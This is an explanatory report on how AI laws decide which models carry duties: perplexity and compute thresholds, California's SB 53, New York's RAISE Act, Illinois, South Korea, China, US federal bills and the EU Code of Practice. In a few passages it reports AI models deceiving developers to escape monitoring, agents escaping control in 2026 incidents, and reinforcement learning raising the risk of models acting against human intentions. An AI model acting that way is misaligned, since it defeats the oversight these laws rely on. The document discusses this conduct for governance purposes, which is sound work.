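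OpenAI's figures support this objection over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that they show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A change in how the models divided text may have distorted the comparison. A perplexity limit would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. It would have mattered more in 2026, when loss began to fall quickly again.

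Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that he argues a developer could worsen its loss figure at almost no cost without weakening the model. A limit on pre-training would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

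Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pre-training, and he proposed combining it with "other measurements", so the two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would add a measure of capability once all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent auditors working inside the companies to check the figures. These additions would measure the danger more directly, but they face problems of hidden ability and disputed evidence that perplexity partly avoids.

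Larsen and colleagues think even a simple perplexity limit would be worthwhile if a reasonable third party enforced it. Their main worry is that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, so capabilities could jump once someone lifted or broke it. They would therefore also restrict research into new pre-training methods, although compliance with that restriction would be much harder to check than a perplexity score.

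Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's post gave no figure for the first limit and did not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. If Heim and Koessler are right that cruder measures should carry lighter duties, perplexity is also too crude to justify halting development. Requiring developers to report their models' perplexity on a shared set of texts to a regulator would be much easier to justify. A sudden fall could then prompt early testing, even of models trained with too little compute to attract attention otherwise.

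## What triggers duties outside the EU?

Most compute thresholds outside the EU are 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The figure first appeared in a US executive order. Three American states and South Korea later adopted it, and the states added a test of the developer's revenue. The duties these thresholds trigger are mostly lighter than the EU's.

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. They had to describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft and how the model performed in safety tests. No model publicly known at the time had used that much compute. A lower threshold, 10^23 operations, applied to models trained primarily on biological sequence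 data. The largest version of the protein model ESM3, trained with about 10^24 operations, would probably have exceeded it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have required quarterly reports.

### California's SB 53

California revived the 10^26 threshold in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's text, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. It is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

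In California, every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, which capability thresholds they use to recognise a catastrophic risk. The companies choose these thresholds themselves. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

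The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must report incidents but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't.

California counts compute more simply than the European Commission does. Its total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but the law doesn't mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and another 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic training data. The EU total is 1.1 × 10^26, but the California total is apparently 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. California also has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule for companies that modify another company's model. Its definition of a frontier developer depends on the compute that the developer itself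 "has used, or intends to use", so a company that fine-tunes another company's frontier model seems to fall outside the law.

A developer also does not have to notify California when a model crosses the threshold. The state may first learn of the model from the transparency report, which the developer can publish on the day of release. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this approach as starting with transparency to build evidence for later regulation.

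The California legislature expected the definitions to become outdated, so it required the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check it. All three considerations favour compute and revenue over capability tests. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

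There is a good case for lowering SB 53's compute threshold, because most of the law's duties don't apply to the 2026 Claude models that, according to Kaplan, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In the law's opening findings, the legislature accepts that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### New York and Illinois

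The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered some smaller models distilled from frontier models, if their compute cost more than $5 million. That clause would have partly closed the distillation loophole that worried Pistillo and Villalobos.

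Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act close to SB 53. MultiState notes that the act now follows California's definition of a covered model, which has no distillation clause. *New York's RAISE Act* (Mondaq), written before the amendments, predicted that a $500 million revenue test would replace the spending test for large developers.

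New York kept some differences. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the Department of Financial Services can enforce the act and write detailed rules without new legislation.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states. Its main addition is an annual independent third-party audit, starting in January 2028. California only asks large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. An auditor could find that a company has not followed its own framework, which is hard to establish from the company's own documents.

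| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Report training plans, security measures and test results | None | None stated in the order | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency report; large developers also need a safety framework and internal-use risk summaries | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation, large developers only | In force since January 2026 |
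| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same model definition as California; further duties for large developers | Transparency duties; large developers also need a safety framework | 72 hours | $1 million per violation | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Closely follows California | As in California, plus annual independent audits | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
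| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, with further risk criteria | Manage risks over the system's life and submit the results to the ministry | No fixed period in the Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| China's generative AI measures | Public service able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and registration of the algorithm | Prompt reporting of illegal content | Suspension of the service, or penalties under other laws | In force since August 2023 |

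The New York penalty comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives the Illinois deadlines.

Using revenue rather than compute spending makes the states' laws easier to apply. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, whereas the cost of a training run depends on how the developer prices its own chips. But a start-up can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has any revenue.

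The deadlines trade off speed against accuracy. If a developer discovers an incident at noon on 1 March 2027, it must report to New York and Illinois by noon on 4 March and to California by 16 March. Three days may be too short to find the cause. But California lets developers amend a report when they learn more, which weakens the argument for its longer deadline.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's parameters is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it does so outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, and that no escape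 by an AI agent had clearly met it by the end of November 2026. The incident must also involve a frontier model, so developers would not have to report one caused by a model just below the threshold.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer becomes "large", and 0.01% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The EU could fine that company up to $300 million. A state could fine a developer for several violations, but it would take 300 fines of $1 million to reach that sum.

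### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which sets safety duties for frontier AI, took effect on 22 January 2026. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, so it is hard to accept officials' description of the Korean duties as a world first, reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026).

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a decree. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that a system counts as "high-performance AI" if its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP. The science ministry cited the US threshold as one reason for choosing this figure, although Trump had revoked the order that introduced the US threshold. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakenly gives the unit as operations per second.

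Compute may not be enough by itself to trigger duties. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes draft rules that combine the compute threshold with risk-based criteria. Operators of high-performance systems must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a way of responding to accidents, and submit the results to the ministry. The Act's fines, at most 30 million won, are far too small to deter a large developer, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any, so the Act depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the Korean government.

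The Act sets separate duties for "high-impact" AI, which it defines by use, for example in healthcare or hiring. The Stimson Center points out that one system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case both sets of duties apply.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. China doesn't use a compute threshold. A provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning it could influence what people think or help them organise. A small public chatbot can meet this test, while a model trained with 10^27 operations would be outside the measures if it were used only inside the company that built it. The trigger suits the government's aim of controlling public information, but gives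 it little warning of dangers that arise during development.

### Should the law regulate the company instead?

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should regulate the behavior of the companies doing the most advanced AI development, instead of testing each model against a threshold. One possible trigger is a company's annual spending on AI research and development, and the paper uses $1 billion as an illustration.

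They argue for regulating companies partly because some risks arise from how a developer operates. A developer can lose its research secrets to a spy, use an unreleased model carelessly in its own laboratories, or combine several models into something more capable than any of them. A law that regulates models one at a time may miss these risks. A company-based law could require good security and internal controls throughout, including for work that has not yet produced a model. Ball has also written a draft statute that defines frontier AI research and development as "any activity intended to develop or train one or more advanced artificial intelligence models".

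The other part of the argument is that spending should identify the leading developers even as training methods change. A company that trains ten models with 5 × 10^25 operations each uses 5 × 10^26 in total, but none of the models reaches the American threshold of 10^26. A $1 billion spending test would easily have covered Anthropic, although most of its 2026 models were below that threshold.

The most serious objection to a spending threshold is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Better methods keep reducing the cost of a given capability, and a specialised biological model may be cheap from the start. A threshold high enough to exempt ordinary start-ups would exempt these developers too. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for other triggers alongside theirs, which is a reasonable answer, but the regulator would still need a way to classify models.

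Spending thresholds are also open to dispute. A large company might spend $1 billion on AI for self-driving cars or advertising, which has little to do with frontier models, so the law would have to define carefully which research counts. A frontier developer might also divide its work among several legal entities, a problem SB 53 addresses by adding up affiliates' revenues. A company-based law also does little about open models once other people have downloaded and modified them.

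SB 53 follows the proposal only in part. A company's revenue matters only if at least one of its models passes the compute threshold, and most duties still concern its frontier models. The whistleblower rules are broader and protect certain employees of a frontier developer who report catastrophic risks from any of its foundation models, including those below 10^26. An employee could therefore be protected when warning the state about a model for which the company has no duty to report incidents.

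### One model in Brussels, Sacramento and Seoul

Suppose an American company with $20 billion in revenue trains a chatbot model using 5 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it in the EU, California and South Korea.

In the EU, the model is five times over the threshold, so the company must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for models with systemic risk, including evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. The basic documentation and copyright duties also apply.

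In California, the same model is at half of SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the law requires no transparency report, safety framework or incident report for it, whatever the company's revenue. The law only encourages the company to report incidents. If the company has also trained a model above the threshold, it is a large frontier developer, but its framework needs to cover only that larger model. The whistleblower protections would cover both models. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires the company to publish a summary of its training data regardless of compute.

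In South Korea, the model is also below the threshold for high-performance AI, so the safety duties do not apply. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes two other groups of duties that could apply. The company must tell users that they are dealing with generative AI and label the AI's output. If the company also offers the model for a high-impact use, such as screening job applicants, it needs a risk management plan and a way for people to intervene. A foreign company this large would also have to appoint a representative in South Korea.

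If the company continued training with another 6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The model would then be a frontier model in California and would meet the compute part of South Korea's test for high-performance AI. The EU duties would stay the same.

### Federal bills and their triggers

Fischer and Presta note that by the end of November 2026, no federal law clearly required developers to report when their AI agents escaped control. The security incidents that summer had prompted several bills with very different triggers.

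Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, with Andy Kim, proposed one of the broadest triggers. Their bill would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share "any new models" with the government before release (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). Taken literally, that would include thousands of small models, so the board would need its own criteria for narrowing them down. On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

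Warner had introduced a separate bill in July with a capability trigger. It covers any model that performs, or "could be modified" to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously endanger national security or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026). Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day (PolicyRisk, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, 2026). This trigger measures danger more directly than compute does, but a developer would have to judge how other people might modify its model.

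The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress uses the EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

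The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would permanently ban AI far beyond human ability and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). It would also pause advanced development and outlaw systems with any of a list of "precursor" traits. The list is a capability threshold that triggers a ban, so any vagueness in it would matter far more than in a law that only requires testing. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

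A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is closer to the state laws. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requirements increase with the size of the developer, and spending on AI development is one test of size, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. Large developers would register with the government and undergo annual independent audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin announced the bill on 23 July, and it was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

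### Would federal law override the states?

The Constitution lets Congress override state laws, but disagreement over whether to do so has been one of the main obstacles to a federal bill. In June, a House draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules.

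In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, negotiated a bill that would have given developers a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

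Supporters of a single standard argue that developers shouldn't have to follow 50 different laws. This is a weak argument against the three states' thresholds, which are very similar, though the states' deadlines and audits differ. Campaign groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) want a federal minimum that states may exceed, and have warned senators against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

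The president has also tried to limit state laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Such an order does not repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or persuade the state to change it.

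California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The state's Office of Emergency Services may also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

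## What is the EU Code of Practice, and what must every provider document?

Article 56 of the AI Act provides for codes of practice that spell out the Act's broadly worded duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does this for model providers. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters are for every provider and cover most of Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk and covers their duties under Article 55.

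### What signing changes

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories keep to the Code. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

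Under the Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act. The AI Office could in principle find that a signatory had carried out every measure and still broken the Act, although that would be awkward because the Commission has declared the Code adequate.

A provider that doesn't sign has to tell the AI Office what it does instead and explain why that is enough. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. For example, the Code gives signatories 14 days to answer most questions from downstream providers, so a non-signatory that allowed itself 30 days would have to explain why 30 is soon enough. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI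 Office knows less about their practices.

The Code is therefore the benchmark even for companies that reject it. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, concludes from the office's first information requests that it expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

Companies can sign some chapters and not others, but they lose the benefits for any chapter they leave out. They can withdraw at any time. The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years, and a new version applies only to companies that sign it. Under Article 53, providers may rely on a code only until a harmonised standard, a technical standard written for EU law, is published. Providers that follow such a standard will be legally presumed to comply, which is stronger protection than the Code offers.

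### How the Code was written

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to write the Code, none of whom could have a financial interest in the outcome. They chaired or co-chaired four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on governance. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts received 427 submissions in an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. They also held workshops for providers and met representatives of the member states and the Parliament.

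The Act called for a finished text by 2 May 2025. The experts were still collecting comments on the third draft at the end of March, and the final version appeared on 10 July.

The third draft had 18 commitments and the final text has 12. The number on systemic risk fell from 16 to 10, while documentation and copyright kept one each. Some of the reduction was only reorganisation. The third draft had a separate commitment to assess risks throughout a model's life, which the final version includes in several other commitments. Each commitment consists of more specific measures. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counted 40 of these in the final text.

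The number of copyright measures fell from six to five. In the final text, the measures on collecting web data apply only to crawlers (programs that automatically copy web pages) that a signatory runs itself or has someone run on its behalf. If a signatory trains on pages that someone else had already collected, the Code leaves the matter to general copyright law. This is a large gap because many developers start from ready-made collections.

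Copyright was also the issue on which the two sides disagreed most. EPRS says rightsholders wanted strict technical rules on the use of their works, while providers wanted more freedom. Neither side got all it wanted. The AI Track's *26 Tech Firms Back EU AI Code as Enforcement Begins* reports that Belgium voted against the Code in the AI Board because it thought the guarantees for creators were too weak. Some developers thought the copyright chapter went much too far.

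Civil society groups took part in drafting the Code. Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* describes the group's work in the copyright discussions and reports that more than 1,400 stakeholders were consulted. *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, by the British non-profit Open Data Institute, objects that signatories do not have to share their documentation beyond the AI Office and downstream providers, and proposes that they also report to the public.

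### Who has signed

The European Commission lists 21 full signatories. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. An earlier version of the list had 28 names. The Commission has since removed eight, none of them a prominent model developer, and added AI Studio Delta. It gives no reason for the removals.

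Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI agreed that part of the Code promotes safety but called the rest "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". Google signed in full but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences.

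On 18 July 2025, Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty, went further than the Act and would slow AI development in Europe. OpenAI, by contrast, saw the Code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Meta could have signed a single chapter, as xAI did two weeks later. The Commission had already made clear that this was possible when Meta refused, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025).

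A company that refuses to sign the Code still cannot ignore it, because a gap analysis measures non-signatories against the same text. Meta's complaint that the Code exceeds the Act therefore matters more, since Meta may have to explain itself on the points it objected to. It can still argue that its own methods are sufficient.

Major Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

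### The Model Documentation Form

Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents of the technical file for the authorities, and Annex XII does the same for the documentation given to downstream providers. The Transparency chapter combines the two in a single *Model Documentation Form*. Signatories may use a different layout, but they must record all the information listed in the form by the time they place the model on the market.

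Most of the form consists of short descriptions. The provider identifies the model and any earlier model it came from, and gives its architecture, release dates, and kinds of input and output. The provider also describes the uses it intends or forbids and the types of product the model is suited to. It explains the main stages of the training process in a recommended 400 words, and the reasons for important design choices in that process in a recommended 200.

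The provider must give more detail about its data, including how it obtained and selected the data and how it acquired the rights to anything it got from third parties. It must also describe how it cleaned the data and any steps it took to detect bias or unsuitable sources, such as those containing illegal images. It reports the computation and energy used in training, and the computation needed to run the model on a sample task. The provider must explain how it arrived at these figures unless the Commission prescribes a method.

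The form has no separate field for test results, even though Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include "the results of its evaluation". The Safety and Security chapter covers these results for models with systemic risk. Providers of other models would be wise to add their results to the form.

Checkboxes beside each field show whether the AI Office, the national authorities or downstream providers may receive the answer. The AI Office gets the most precise figures, and the others often get only a range or nothing. The following extract is for an imaginary model, Tern-70B, with 70 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens of training data.

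| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Dense transformer | Dense transformer | Dense transformer |
| Intended uses | Drafting, translation and programming help | Same | Same |
| Number of parameters | 7.0 × 10^10 | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
| Maximum text input | 128,000 tokens | Not provided | 128,000 tokens |
| Size of training data | 1.2 × 10^13 tokens | 1 × 10^13 tokens | Not provided |
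| Training time | 37 days; 150,000 H100-days | 1–3 months | Not provided |
| Training compute | 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Not provided |
| Energy used in training | 4.2 × 10^3 MWh | 4.2 × 10^3 MWh | Not provided |
| Hardware needed to run it | Not provided | Not provided | Four Nvidia H100s |

The compute figure comes from the formula 6 × P × D. The training time assumes 4,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation, and the energy figure assumes 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. The AI Office could use the same arithmetic to check whether a provider's answers are consistent with one another. If Tern's developer had reported 50,000 H100-days instead of 150,000, its chips would have had to run at about 118% of their peak speed.

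A national authority could not do this check nearly as well. For example, it would see the same figure, 10^25 FLOP, for models trained with 1.2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. This is defensible, because national authorities need the information mainly to assess high-risk products built on somebody else's model, while the Commission supervises the model itself.

Downstream providers learn what kinds of data the model was trained on, where the data came from and how the provider processed it, but nothing about compute or energy. A company building a recruitment tool on Tern-70B would know that the developer had used web pages and user data. It would not automatically receive the developer's description of what it did about bias in that data, which is surprising, because a recruiter could obviously use it.

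However, the company can ask for information. Under the Code's text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories must give downstream providers their part of the documentation without waiting for a request. If a downstream provider asks for further information that it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits or to comply with the Act, signatories must supply it within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. They may still protect their trade secrets.

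The authorities receive their parts of the documentation only on request. National authorities have to go through the AI Office, which must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for what is strictly necessary. Everyone who receives the documentation has to keep it confidential and secure. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of it.

Providers must update the documentation when they change the model, and keep the old versions until ten years after the model reached the market. If Tern-70B reaches the market on 1 March 2027, its developer must keep the old versions until 1 March 2037. An investigator could then find out what the developer knew about the model years and several updates earlier.

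### The public summary of training content

The documentation on the form is confidential by default, but every provider must publish the summary of training content. The Code doesn't cover this duty. Signatories and non-signatories must both use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025), which also contains instructions.

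The summary is meant to help people enforce their rights. A newspaper might want to know whether a developer copied its articles, or a social network user whether a model was trained on their posts. Researchers and downstream providers can also use it to judge which languages or groups the data underrepresents. It covers all stages of training, but not documents that a model looks up while answering a question.

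In the first part of the template, providers report the size of their training data in very broad ranges. The three ranges for text are less than one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, and more than ten trillion. The top of the middle range is ten thousand times the bottom, so it reveals almost nothing about how a company trained its model.

The second part lists the sources, with a level of detail that depends on how the provider got them:

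- **Public datasets.** The provider names each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets it used for that kind of content.
- **Licensed data.** It only has to disclose that it has licences and for what kinds of content, since the rightsholders already know.
- **Other private datasets.** It names the main ones if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms.
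- **Pages it crawled itself.** It names its crawlers, gives the dates, describes the types of website and lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content.
- **User data.** It discloses whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services.
- **Synthetic data.** It names the models on the market that generated the data and describes any others.

The last part covers what the provider did to respect copyright opt-outs and to remove illegal content.

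Suppose Tern-70B's developer took eight trillion tokens from public datasets. It would have to name every dataset that contributed more than 240 billion tokens. If it also crawled two million websites, it would have to list the 200,000 that supplied the most content. A small or medium-sized company would have to list only 1,000, because it may list either 1,000 websites or 5% of those it crawled, whichever is fewer.

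A large publisher would probably find its website on the longer list, but a novelist with a small website probably wouldn't, even if the developer had copied every page. The Commission recommends but doesn't require that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular website. The template also doesn't require a list of individual works, and the AI Office won't check whether a provider used a particular work. The Commission considers this much detail more than a "summary" needs. That is a fair reading of the word, but it makes the document more useful to large rightsholders than to individual authors, who have the fewest other ways to find out whether their work was used.

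A provider must publish the summary on its website, and wherever else it distributes the model, by the day it places the model on the market. If it continues training the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish. They may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover, as long as they explain them.

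### The Copyright chapter

EU law generally allows text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) of works that the user can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. A provider's copyright policy must respect these reservations in particular, and the Copyright chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, turns the policy requirement into five measures. A signatory must write the policy in a single document and decide who in the company is responsible for it. Its crawlers must not bypass paywalls, and must avoid websites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent commercial infringers. They must also obey robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a website they may visit, and other widely accepted machine-readable opt-outs. The signatory must take proportionate steps to stop its models from reproducing training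 content unlawfully, and must forbid infringing uses in its terms. It must also give rightsholders a contact point and deal with their complaints.

A company that does all this can still infringe copyright, and the courts decide whether it has. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled in a case against OpenAI that song lyrics a model had memorised and reproduced were infringing copies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies two other unsettled questions: which opt-outs besides robots.txt count as machine-readable, and whether the copyright policy has to cover training outside the EU. Recital 106 supports applying the policy there, but a recital only helps to interpret the law and creates no duty by itself. The second question matters because many of the largest developers are American.

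### What open-source providers can leave out

Open-source providers do not have to prepare the documentation for the authorities and for downstream providers. To qualify, they must publish the parameters and the other required information, and use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. A licence that prohibited commercial use would probably not meet this condition, even if anyone could download the model.

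The exemption makes sense for facts that people can find in the published files, such as the number of parameters. Those files don't reveal what the developer trained the model on, so the copyright policy and training summary remain compulsory. One drawback is that downstream providers building on an exempt open model have no right under these rules to an answer when the published material is unclear.

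An open-source model loses the exemption once it counts as posing systemic risk. If Tern-70B were open-source, its developer would not need the form at 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but would have to complete all of it if further training took the total past 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B is already past that threshold, although Meta has until August 2027 to comply.

### How good are the published summaries?

Outsiders can read the training summaries, but they can't assess the documentation that providers keep for the AI Office. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every summary published by January 2026. They first checked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no summaries from any of them, although many major providers had released updated models since the template came out. Google and OpenAI had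 told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working on understanding the requirements, while Mistral did not respond.

The search found four summaries, all from smaller organisations or open-source projects, and one similar document from Microsoft. To grade them, the researchers broke the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider had given its name and whether a list of datasets was complete. They scored each check as zero, a half or one and gave the important ones more weight. They calculated separate results for transparency (how clear and complete the information was) and usefulness (whether people could find, understand and act on it).

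| Model | Organisation | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The best of these show that the template is manageable even for an organisation with few lawyers. The Swiss summary had every field filled in, and its main fault was some irrelevant detail. SpeakLeash lost marks for referring readers to other documents instead of describing its datasets in the summary. Microsoft's document was missing whole sections. When asked whether it had trained on public data, the company answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

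Microsoft's grade is a little unfair. The company had not labelled the document as its official summary, and Phi-4 came out before August 2025, so the deadline for an official one has not passed. Some of the high scores also need careful interpretation. Bria AI trains only on licensed data, and the template asks very little about such data, so the company had fewer opportunities to lose marks. The researchers treated optional fields as compulsory to reward providers that volunteered more. One researcher did the scoring and another checked it. Most importantly, they could grade only how well each provider had filled in the template and had no way to check whether the answers were true.

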